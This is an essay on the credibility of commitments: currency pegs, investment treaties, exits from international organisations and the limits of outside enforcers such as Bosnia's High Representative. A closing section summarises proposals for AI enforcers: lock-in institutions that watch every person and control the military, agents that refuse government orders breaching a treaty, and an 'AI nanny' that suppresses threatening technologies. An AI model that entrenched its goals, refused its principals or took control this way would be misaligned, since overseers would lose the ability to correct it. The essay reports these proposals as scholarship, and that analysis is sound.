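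Existing measures of credibility covered too few of the 170 economies that Arvai and Duque Gabriel studied over seven decades, so they inferred credibility from inflation. In their model, a central bank is tempted to create surprise inflation, and the temptation varies from region to region within a country. The more the regions' temptations move together, the less they cancel out, which makes policy more erratic and inflation higher. Nobody can observe this correlation, so they pick the value that makes the model's inflation match actual inflation. Credibility is 100 percent minus the correlation.

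| | 1972–1985 | 1986–1999 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, average inflation | 14.5% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Italy, credibility | 19% | 85% | 99% |
| Germany, average inflation | 4.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Germany, credibility | 85% | 97% | 99.8% |

Italy's score rose because its inflation fell, so we cannot infer from the score whether Italians had come to trust their central bank. Still, the score tends to be higher where central bank governors stay longer in office and, in the 43 countries with data, where expectations of inflation are steadier. It is only weakly related to laws that protect central bank independence.

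Arvai and Duque Gabriel then study 282 occasions on which a country moved to a more rigid exchange rate. Countries often peg because inflation is already high, so they first estimate how likely each country was to peg, given its recent inflation, growth and other conditions. They give more weight to pegs that these conditions did not predict. Spain's 1994 peg to the mark, which had more to do with joining the euro than with these conditions, gets more weight than Ukraine's 2000 peg to the dollar, which followed an economic crisis. Five years after pegging, prices were 13.4 percent lower and output was 4 percent higher than they would have been without the peg.

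Less credible countries should gain more from pegging because they have more credibility to import, and they did gain more on inflation. The estimates imply that pegging lowers the price level over five years by about 20 percent in a country with a credibility score of 60, by 10 percent at a score of 70, and not at all at about 79. For growth, the difference between more and less credible countries was not statistically significant.

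The inflation result partly reflects how the measure is constructed. A low score means a country has had high inflation, and a country with 20 percent inflation has more room to improve than one with 3 percent. Any policy that reduced inflation would probably produce the same pattern, whether or not it worked by importing credibility.

The estimates also leave out many of the cases that matter most for exit. Arvai and Duque Gabriel drop pegs that ended within five years, so their results describe the effects of pegs that last, and a failure as quick as Britain's in 1992 would not count against pegging. They also drop countries with inflation above 100 percent in the year before the peg, which excludes a case like Argentina's in 1991. In their model, a peg like Italy's in the 1980s would last only about five years on average if leaving cost 5 percent of GDP.

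### Currency boards and announced pegs

Currency boards looked even better than ordinary pegs in the 1990s. An IMF (1998) article reports that a board lowered annual inflation by about 3.5 percentage points. Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (2000), in *Currency boards*, attribute the lower inflation to slower money creation and to people's willingness to hold more money. If the money supply grows by 10 percent, prices rise by about 7 percent when people want to hold 3 percent more money, but by only about 2 percent when they want to hold 8 percent more. Growth was also higher, though this may have been a rebound from the slumps that preceded many boards. Ghosh (1998), in an earlier *Currency Boards* paper, still found lower inflation after accounting for which countries choose a board.

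Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf also found "virtually no 'involuntary' exits" from currency boards. Argentina's collapsed less than two years later. Colonial boards had rarely faced a test like Argentina's, and there were few modern boards. By the middle of 2000, those of Hong Kong, Argentina, Estonia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Bosnia had existed for a combined total of about 46 years. Even if each had faced a 5 percent risk of collapse every year, the chance of no collapse in that time would have been 9 percent.

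Writing after Argentina's collapse, Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues (2008) still found in *Currency Boards in Retrospect and Prospect* that currency boards lowered inflation and did not make countries markedly more vulnerable to crises. The rigidity of boards has a drawback, however. *Pegs, Floats, and Forests* (2026) cites a comparison of eastern European countries in which those with boards had less uncertainty about inflation than those with inflation targets, but were less able to absorb shocks to output.

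A government can also peg its exchange rate without announcing it, or announce a peg and not keep it. Guisinger and Singer (2010), in *Exchange Rate Proclamations and Inflation-Fighting Credibility*, compared what 110 countries declared from 1974 to 2004 with what their exchange rates did. Governments did not keep almost a quarter of the pegs they announced. Pegs that governments kept but never announced did not measurably lower inflation. For a typical democracy with an independent central bank, Guisinger and Singer predict inflation of 6.6 percent with a peg that is both announced and kept, and 8.4 percent with one that is kept but not announced.

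Ghosh, Qureshi and Tsangarides (2014), in *On the Value of Words*, found a larger gap of about 4 percentage points in 146 emerging and developing countries. They argue that announcing a peg raises the penalty for abandoning it, so people trust it more. This is good evidence for the theory of tying hands, but governments may also announce a peg when they are unusually determined to keep it. Guisinger and Singer compare each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between countries but not changes in a government's determination.

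Researchers disagree about how often governments keep these promises. The IMF (2009) reports that central banks that formally commit to a peg maintain it in nearly every case, which is hard to reconcile with the one-quarter figure from Guisinger and Singer. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Guisinger and Singer use a classification that accounts for black-market exchange rates, so a government that holds its official rate while people trade dollars at another price may count as having broken its promise.

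In developing democracies, inflation was also about 3.4 percentage points lower if the government had kept its announced peg for the past three years than if it had broken the peg throughout that period. In other developing countries, the difference was only 1.3 points. Guisinger and Singer suggest that voters can punish a democratic government for breaking its word, and that resisting pressure for easy money is a more convincing signal in a democracy.

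### Domestic checks and bond markets

A central bank's independence depends on politicians not interfering with it. Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, therefore predict that independence lowers inflation more in countries with more veto players. They expect the number of veto players to make no difference to a peg, and expect pegs to help most where people cannot easily tell how much of their inflation the government caused, because anyone can check an exchange rate. Their cross-country tests support these predictions, and the first prediction fits Rogoff's argument that slow legislatures protect central banks.

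Broz's *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes* argues that governments with opaque political systems choose commitments that are easy to observe, such as pegs, while those with more open systems can rely on an independent central bank. If so, a simple comparison of countries with and without pegs is partly a comparison of closed and open political systems.

A commitment can also reassure investors about one risk while making them worry about another. *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?* compares government borrowing costs in 12 euro members and 10 other developed countries. When investors mainly feared inflation, they charged countries with their own currencies more as inflation rose, but not euro members. Debt and deficits made little difference until the late 2000s. Since then, investors have penalized euro members for them more heavily and for longer than other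 countries. A euro member in trouble cannot devalue or order its central bank to create money, so investors worry less about inflation but more about default.

### Do investment treaties attract investment?

The obvious test of investment treaties' credibility is whether foreign companies invest more in countries that sign them. *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Increase Foreign Direct Investment to Developing Countries?* (Neumayer and Spess, 2005) estimated that going from relatively few treaties to relatively many could raise a country's foreign investment by roughly 44 to 93 percent. *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract FDI?* (Hallward-Driemeier, 2003) followed investment from rich countries into 31 developing ones and found little effect.

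Countries often sign investment treaties while they are privatizing companies and opening up to trade, and companies that already plan to invest may lobby for a treaty. Aisbett (2009), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties and Foreign Direct Investment*, found that the strong correlation between treaties and investment no longer held after accounting for which countries sign treaties.

*Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, 2021) is probably the most thorough summary of the evidence, combining 2,107 estimates from 74 studies. It concludes that the average effect of investment treaties on foreign investment is negligible or zero. Given what governments can lose in arbitration, this counts against signing a treaty mainly to attract investment, although individual treaties may still have persuaded some companies to invest.

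An average over all signatories could also hide gains for some and losses for others. In *Contingent Credibility* (2011), Allee and Peinhardt compared countries that investors had taken to ICSID with countries that had faced no claims there. Treaties increased investment in countries without claims, but investment fell in countries that faced a claim and fell further in those that lost a case.

Allee and Peinhardt argue that investment falls because a claim publicizes a broken promise. If so, a treaty would constrain a government through investors' reactions as well as through damages. But the events that lead to claims also scare investors directly. Many companies would have avoided Argentina after its 2002 devaluation even if nobody had sued. The study is more convincing evidence that claims and lost investment go together than that claims cause the loss.

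### Binding or screening?

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A member that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the IMF's approval. Members can delay accepting it indefinitely. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for economic conditions. She attributed this mainly to competition for business and concern for reputation rather than to pressure from the IMF.

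Von Stein (2005) studied the same case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and reached the opposite conclusion. She argues that governments accept Article VIII when they are already willing and able to keep payments free of restrictions, so acceptance mostly identifies those governments.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 governments, and half of them have strong finances:

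| | Governments | Number that sign | Chance of restricting payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong finances | 50 | 40 | 10% |
| Weak finances | 50 | 10 | 50% |

The treaty has no effect here, since each government is as likely to restrict payments whether or not it signs. Yet on average 9 of the 50 signatories restrict payments (18 percent), compared with 21 of the 50 others (42 percent), so the treaty seems to cut restrictions by 24 percentage points. If the treaty instead lowered weak governments' risk of restricting payments from 50 to 40 percent, the apparent effect would rise only to 26 points. The simple comparison therefore barely distinguishes a useful treaty from a useless one.

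If researchers can measure financial strength, they can compare strong signatories with strong non-signatories, and weak with weak. This comparison removes the gap in the first version but leaves a gap of 10 points among the weak in the second. Some relevant factors, such as a finance minister's belief in free trade, are very hard to measure, so Von Stein corrected for governments' hidden willingness to sign, much as Przeworski and Vreeland did for IMF programmes. After this correction, the treaty had little effect of its own.

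Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about how hidden motives are distributed. They matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. But matching works only for traits that researchers can measure. Simmons and Hopkins also point out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, as it does in the second version of the example.

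Changes of government offer a cleaner test, because a new government did not choose to sign. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that Article VIII made restrictions less likely even when power moved to the left, toward parties more inclined to restrict payments. This makes a binding effect more likely, although a new government may also avoid restrictions because businesses have come to rely on free payments.

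### Counting exits

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched mainly through news reports for every time a state left a formal international organisation, meaning one with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Averell Schmidt used the United Nations' treaty records to count *unilateral exits*, in which one state leaves a multilateral treaty that still binds the others. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, and the United Nations University brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give these totals:

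| | Organisations | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1914–2022 | 1945–2010 |
| Exits | 387 | 572 |
| Scale | 534 organisations | 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties |

The first count comes to three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and the second to one exit for every 130 ratifications. The counts overlap because a state that leaves an organisation usually leaves its founding treaty too. Neither includes abandoned currency pegs, Argentina's early repayment of the IMF or India's withdrawal from its bilateral investment treaties.

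States threaten to leave much more often than they leave. By some calculations, they carry out about 10 percent of their threats. Some of the others may have worked, so an unfulfilled threat is not necessarily a bluff. In 2018 the United States said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail, but it stayed after winning lower costs.

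About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and rejoined in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and 1970 and rejoined both times.

States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when they are losing power and expect to have less influence later. Nationalist and populist governments are not systematically more likely to leave. Most exits involve one state with its own complaint, but some come in clusters. Countries that would fight alongside Germany left the League of Nations in the 1930s, and eight states followed Britain out of the UN's industrial development agency between 2012 and 2017.

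Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link between tough enforcement and exit, but other researchers disagree. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one study in which organisations with more authority lost more members and another that found no relationship.

Even if enforcement and exit are not linked across countries, enforcement could still make states leave. A government that hates being judged by outsiders can refuse to join, so strict organisations start with more willing members. These organisations may also offer more in return, as the EU does with its single market. Either could offset the resentment that enforcement causes among members.

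### The American list of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of these, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, are formal organisations of the kind von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations, and its planned exits from them roughly equal the usual worldwide total of about 3.5 withdrawals a year. Most of the rest are UN bodies, funds and forums, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so there is no membership to withdraw from.

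The narrower count understates the announcement's importance, because the list also includes the UN's main climate convention, which underlies the Paris Agreement. The United States also left the World Health Organization that month, under an earlier decision. But it kept its seat on the UN Security Council, with its veto, and remained the World Bank's largest shareholder. This fits the broader pattern of states leaving bodies in which they have little influence. Some of the announced exits may never take effect, and a later president could reverse others.

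### What leaving costs

A damaged reputation is hard to measure, so *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) looks for its effects on how others treat a state that has left an international organisation. Analysts rate such a state as a greater political risk, and investors have less confidence in it. It is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states sign fewer treaties with it. The size of the reputational loss depends on the previous reputations of both the state and the organisation.

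Each measure has limits. A government that leaves organisations may be a new one that would have alarmed investors anyway, so their alarm may not be a reaction to the exit. The Security Council measure cannot capture damage to the United States or Britain, because they are permanent members and do not stand for election.

Schmidt's method deals with part of this problem. He compares how many agreements a state's former treaty partners ratified with it before and after it left, and does the same for states outside the treaty. Suppose the partners' ratifications fall from 10 a year to 8, while those of outsiders fall from 10 to 9. Something other than the exit, such as a new government's foreign policy, may have deterred both groups, so he attributes only the extra fall of 1 to the exit. To avoid confusing the effects of one exit with those of later ones, he studies only the 222 exits in which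 a state was the first to leave.

In the seven years after a state left a treaty, its partners in that treaty ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it. States outside the treaty showed no similar drop, although exits are public and they could have drawn the same conclusions about the state's reliability. Schmidt's explanation is that breaking a promise mainly damages relations with those who received it. The drop extended to agreements on other subjects only when the state had left a security or economic treaty. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known the exit was coming.

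Comparing partners with outsiders cannot control for a quarrel that affects only the partners. If a state leaves a fisheries treaty because it has fallen out with the other members, they might have signed fewer agreements with it even if it had stayed. This concern is plausible given the finding that departing states' preferences have usually drifted away from those of other members.

Material costs seem smaller. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states leaving economic organisations suffered limited economic losses on average. Some of these states could get the same benefits elsewhere. A study they cite found that states leaving investment treaties remained bound by most of the legal obligations they were trying to escape, because investors could use other treaties.

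This average is a poor guide to what exit would cost a state that has stayed. Suppose leaving would cost half of an organisation's members 1 percent of GDP and the other half 10 percent. If only members in the first group ever leave, researchers will find that exit costs 1 percent. Britain's departure from the EU probably reduced its output by at least 4 percent, which suggests that the average could greatly understate the cost of leaving a deep commitment.

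### Why exits are rare

Exits may be rare partly because outside commitments are strong. Estonia and Lithuania kept their currency boards through severe recessions in 2009, when devaluation must have been tempting. But exits would also be rare if most treaties required little of their members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggested in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states obey most agreements because the agreements mainly require what states would have done anyway.

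Governments may also have stopped keeping a promise without formally withdrawing. A dataset of exchange-rate regimes would list Ecuador as dollarized even during the years when its central bank was lending heavily to the government. Poland counts as an EU member throughout its dispute with the Court of Justice. Spain refused for years to pay awards under the Energy Charter Treaty before it left. Guisinger and Singer's method can detect when a government lets its exchange rate slip, but not when it holds the rate and drains the reserves that back it.

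Case histories reveal this kind of evasion, but they exaggerate how common it is, because people write about currencies that collapse and courts that governments defy, and rarely about pegs that cause no trouble. The statistics have the opposite bias, because they give the few years in which keeping a promise was painful the same weight as the many in which it was easy.

A fairer test would use only the painful years and count evasion as well as exit. For currency pegs, researchers could start with deep recessions and check the central bank's balance sheet as well as the exchange rate. For courts, they could take rulings against policies a government badly wanted to keep and see whether it changed them. Researchers would have far fewer cases and would have to judge what counts as painful, but rare exits would then be much better evidence of strong commitments.

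## Why outside enforcers need the cooperation of those they bind

A painful promise is more likely to survive if someone can enforce it, which involves four tasks. Someone has to detect a breach, judge it, impose a penalty and carry the penalty out. Outside enforcers rarely do all of this alone:

| | Detects | Judges | Imposes the penalty | Carries it out | Needs from the bound party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
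| Currency board | People who hold the currency | The same people | The same people, by selling | Central bank, by paying out reserves | Honest accounts and officials who keep paying |
| Dollarization | Depositors and lenders | The same people | The same people, by withdrawing money or refusing loans | Local banks, by paying out dollars | Honest accounts and a legislature that leaves deposits alone |
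| Arbitration | The investor | Tribunal | Tribunal | Finance ministry, or foreign courts that seize assets | Officials who pay |
| EU law | Companies, citizens, Commission | Court of Justice and national judges | The same courts | National officials, or the Commission by deducting fines | Judges who apply rulings and officials who obey them |
| IMF lending | IMF staff | Executive Board | Executive Board | IMF, by keeping its money | Accurate statistics and a legislature that passes the promised laws |

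Outside enforcers often rely on a government's own figures to detect violations. The European Commission, for example, had been monitoring Greece's compliance with the EU's budget deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP using figures supplied by the Greek government. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP.

The IMF can withhold a payment without local help, but only the country's own legislature can pass a tax law. Other enforcers need local help even to collect a penalty, as investors with unpaid arbitration awards against Spain have found. A currency board can stop a central bank from printing money, but it can't stop provinces from printing substitutes, as they did in Argentina.

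### Easy promises

Governments obey most treaties even though outside enforcers depend on their cooperation. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and so thought that advice and money help more than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to sign. Governments may comply without much enforcement because they sign less demanding treaties, so high compliance doesn't show that enforcement is useless.

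In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment lasting only two periods, but no punishment, even a permanent one, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5 percent interest rate.

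Many treaties have required little of their members. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides had planned. Countries made most of their early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before ratifying the Montreal Protocol.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded more of its members, and they cheated. Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* was 20 percent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of.

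The START treaty is harder to explain, because it cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the cuts may not have differed much from what would have happened anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's later history fits the theory better. It came to require a complete phase-out of many chemicals, and it restricts trade in them with countries outside the treaty.

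World trade rules also became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the new trade rules without this change. But the WTO still depended on its members to appoint appeal judges, and a single member could block the appointments. The United States did so, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing government could then keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear.

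### Why anyone obeys

The economist Lester Telser called an agreement *self-enforcing* if each side keeps it only because it expects to do better by continuing than by ending it. Such an agreement needs no judge or police.

Even a government with police depends on cooperation. A ruler can't personally overpower a nation, so the ruler needs soldiers and officials to choose to follow orders. Each of them obeys partly because they expect the others to obey too and to punish a refusal. If enough of them expect disobedience instead, the ruler loses power even though no law has changed. An external enforcer has the same problem, and most of the officials it relies on work for someone else.

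In *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, Carrubba and Gabel model an international court that can rule against governments but can't enforce its rulings. The governments all gain if everyone follows a set of rules, but each is sometimes tempted to break them. In models of this kind, the court helps by identifying which breaches the other governments should punish and which they should excuse. It has authority only as long as governments expect to be punished for defying it.

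Suppose a government would lose 6 by obeying a ruling and 10 if the other members retaliated against it for disobeying. The government obeys if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 60 percent. If another member has just defied the court and gone unpunished, the government may put the chance at only 50 percent and defy the court too. Because each unpunished defiance makes the next one more likely, a court that foresees this has reason to avoid rulings that powerful members would refuse to accept.

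In a 2008 study, Carrubba, Gabel and Charles Hankla looked for such caution in the EU's Court of Justice. Governments can submit opinions in each other's cases, and the Court was more likely to side with a government that had more support from the others. This fits the model, but governments may also be more willing to support the side with the better legal argument.

### Supporters at home

A government that defies an international institution can face punishment at home as well as from other governments. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, describes the theory that international institutions work by mobilizing people inside a country who want it to comply.

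In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. After the WTO ruled against the tariffs, the EU prepared to retaliate with tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including Florida citrus. This gave orange growers in Florida, an electorally important state, a reason to oppose protection for steelmakers. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, though he said he did so because they had achieved their purpose.

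The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin points out that people whom compliance would hurt can organize too. Steelmakers, for example, had lobbied for the tariffs and fought to keep them. A ruling may therefore start a political contest that the enforcer's supporters lose.

An enforcer with domestic supporters depends less on ministers but more on judges, companies and voters. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, relies on national judges, and Poland's government responded by replacing judges.

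### Gunboats and customs houses

Before 1914, creditors sometimes had much stronger tools. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier, in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, studied governments that defaulted between 1870 and 1913. They use the term *supersanctions* for military pressure on a defaulting country or foreign control of its finances. After a supersanction, they estimate:

- the country spent almost 100 percent less time in default
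- its chance of defaulting on new debt fell by more than 60 percent
- the extra interest it had to pay fell by about 8 percentage points, which would save £80,000 a year on a loan of £1 million.

In 1905, for example, the United States took charge of customs collection in the Dominican Republic. It gave the Dominican government 45 percent of the revenue and reserved the rest mainly for creditors. President Theodore Roosevelt had announced the previous December that the United States would intervene in Latin American countries that failed to meet their obligations. In another study, Mitchener and Weidenmier found that the bonds of countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 percent on average after the announcement and the actions that supported it.

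These estimates probably overstate what force achieved. A country in default pays very high interest, and its borrowing costs usually fall once it settles with creditors, whether or not force brought about the settlement. The political scientist Michael Tomz also argues that creditor countries seldom sent warships over unpaid bonds. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902, but much of the dispute concerned harm to their citizens and their property. The rise in bond prices is better evidence that investors valued American enforcement, because it followed a change in US policy. However, investors may also have expected the United States to prevent wars and revolutions.

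Foreign creditors who controlled a country's revenue needed local staff to collect it. In 1881 the Ottoman sultan let a council of creditors collect taxes on goods such as salt and alcohol, partly so that his government could borrow again. The council came to employ more than 5,000 people, most of them Ottoman subjects. When it went to war against Britain and France in 1914, the empire stopped paying bondholders in those countries, and the council could not make it resume.

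In Egypt, resentment of European control over the government's finances helped cause a revolt, and Britain invaded in 1882. Britain also had other reasons to invade, including the Suez Canal. After the invasion, British officials ran much of the government through Egyptian ministers and civil servants. Few unpaid debts would justify the expense of occupying a country, so creditors could rarely rely on occupation to enforce repayment.

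### Bosnia's High Representative

The Dayton peace agreement ended Bosnia's war in 1995. It divided the country into two largely self-governing parts, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska, under a weak central state. It also created a High Representative, an international official to oversee the civilian side of the peace. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of countries and organizations supporting the agreement, authorized the High Representative to impose laws and remove elected officials. Diplomats call these the Bonn powers, after the city where the council met.

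The powers achieved a lot at first. In 1998 the High Representative introduced licence plates that did not reveal which part of Bosnia a car came from, which made it safer to drive across the old front lines. A year later he imposed laws to return homes to people who had fled the war. Local housing offices had about 200,000 claims to decide, and many officials delayed or refused. The High Representative dismissed some of these officials, and by 2004 the offices had resolved more than 90 percent of the claims.

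Dismissing people was less effective when nobody willing to cooperate could replace them. In June 2004 the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials because Republika Srpska had not helped to arrest Radovan Karadžić, its wartime leader. Karadžić remained free until Serbia arrested him in Belgrade four years later.

In 2023 Republika Srpska's parliament passed laws to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions and to ignore Bosnia's Constitutional Court. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, annulled the laws and made it a crime to defy his decisions. Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, signed the laws anyway. In February 2025 Bosnia's state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. The next day Republika Srpska's parliament barred the state's courts and police from operating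 there, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

Dodik paid a fine instead of going to prison, but he lost the presidency, and in October 2025 the parliament repealed several of the laws that had started the confrontation. This was a success for the High Representative, but it was mostly due to prosecutors and judges in Bosnia. The United States had also been negotiating quietly with Republika Srpska and lifted its sanctions on Dodik that month. His party's candidate then narrowly won the election to replace him, after promising to continue his policies.

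A single official can also obstruct the High Representative. In July 2025 Schmidt ordered funding for technology to identify voters and count ballots. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), from Schmidt's own office, describes how the state finance minister, a member of Dodik's party, did not authorize carrying unspent money into the new year's budget. Schmidt could impose a law by himself, but he needed someone at the ministry to release the money, so in February 2026 he issued another ruling that let the deputy minister sign instead.

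Republic of Srpska (2026), in a submission to the UN Security Council, accuses the High Representative's office of illegally ruling Bosnia by decree. Its leaders argue that the Dayton agreement never gave the office these powers. Defenders reply that the agreement gave the High Representative final authority to interpret its civilian provisions, and that the Security Council supported the Bonn decisions. Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin raised a practical objection in 2003, arguing that the High Representative's powers were holding back Bosnian democracy. If an outsider will pass an unpopular but necessary law, local politicians can oppose it without having to offer an alternative.

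The High Representative has depended on foreign backers as much as on Bosnian officials. Russia and China never recognized Schmidt as High Representative. He announced his resignation in May 2026, citing "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington, according to BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026). The United States wanted his successor to hand power over to Bosnian institutions. France, Germany and Britain wanted the office to keep its full powers, as Goran Katić reports in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika*.

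Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative on 1 July. The council's steering board hoped to choose a permanent successor by 14 July but could not agree, and the post was still vacant on 30 October, according to DTT-NET's *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute* (2026). In October, Crishock warned that Republika Srpska was bypassing state institutions and gradually separating from Bosnia in practice, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH*. Politika's *Ана Тришић Бабић* (2026) reports that Ana Trišić-Babić, who had briefly been Republika Srpska's acting president, said in November that Sarajevo was getting used to life without a High Representative.

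The Bonn powers had not changed, but politicians in Republika Srpska had less reason to expect that anyone would back the use of them. Dominican customs were easier to control from outside because most of the money passed through a few ports, while running elections or returning homes to their owners takes cooperation from officials across a whole country. Both enforcers relied on people who could refuse to do the work, unlike an AI that needed no human staff.

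## Binding humanity to a superintelligent enforcer

Bosnia's High Representative could impose a law but needed someone at the finance ministry to release the money. By contrast, if AI systems did the inspecting, judging and policing, all four tasks of enforcement could go ahead without help from the people bound by the rule. Proposals for AI enforcement range from an AI that enforces a constitution on the whole world to AI agents that refuse orders to break a treaty.

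### Preserving a goal and defending it

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The argument doesn't assume superintelligence, so lock-in might not require a superintelligent enforcer. The paper also doesn't predict that people will choose to build such institutions.

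The institution would first have to preserve its goal. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters thought, but an AI that had discussed hundreds of hard cases with the founders could store far more. Its memory wouldn't have to decay either. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1 percent chance of error, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. Keeping copies on several continents would protect them from local disasters.

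It would also need AI systems that keep pursuing the goal. This is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting fresh copies of the original AI to judge hard cases, briefing each copy differently and checking whether they agree. The institution could also reset its working AIs often. If a question still caused trouble, a cautious institution could choose a safe but inferior option, or stop anyone from investigating it.

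Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's military and economic powers agree to set it up. Many coups succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and AI soldiers loyal to the goal would do neither. In an extreme version, one AI would watch each person. They roughly estimate that the computing power for this cost about $10 an hour per person in 2022. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, and they think much less surveillance would be enough. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

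They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution. The power would train an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It would then give this AGI control of the military and police, or build military and police AIs that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. The power would also store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares consulting the AGI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

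Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely in much the same way. Each would have to verify that all the military and police AIs in both countries were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

A temporary arrangement could also become permanent. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

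### Agents that refuse and a nanny that retires

The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a weaker device, AI agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a designated treaty. Suppose a treaty bans attacks on power grids, and an official tells an agent to hide malware in a foreign grid in case of war. The agent would find the relevant provision and consider what it could mean. If the text was unclear, it might consult other international law or rulings by the treaty's arbitrators. It would then estimate the chance that the task breached the treaty, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

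These agents wouldn't punish anyone. The government could still withdraw from the treaty, give the job to people or use an agent the treaty didn't cover, perhaps in another department. The agents' refusal could still matter, because governments that replace officials with AI lose people who might have refused an illegal order or told the press. The article cites experiments in which machine agents obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did. It also suggests that treaty-following agents could make some promises nearly irrevocable, such as a promise by a leading AI power to share the benefits with weaker states.

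The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants an enforcer with more power but a limited term. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would have instructions to:

- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of necessities
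- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- stay open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals
- avoid changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.

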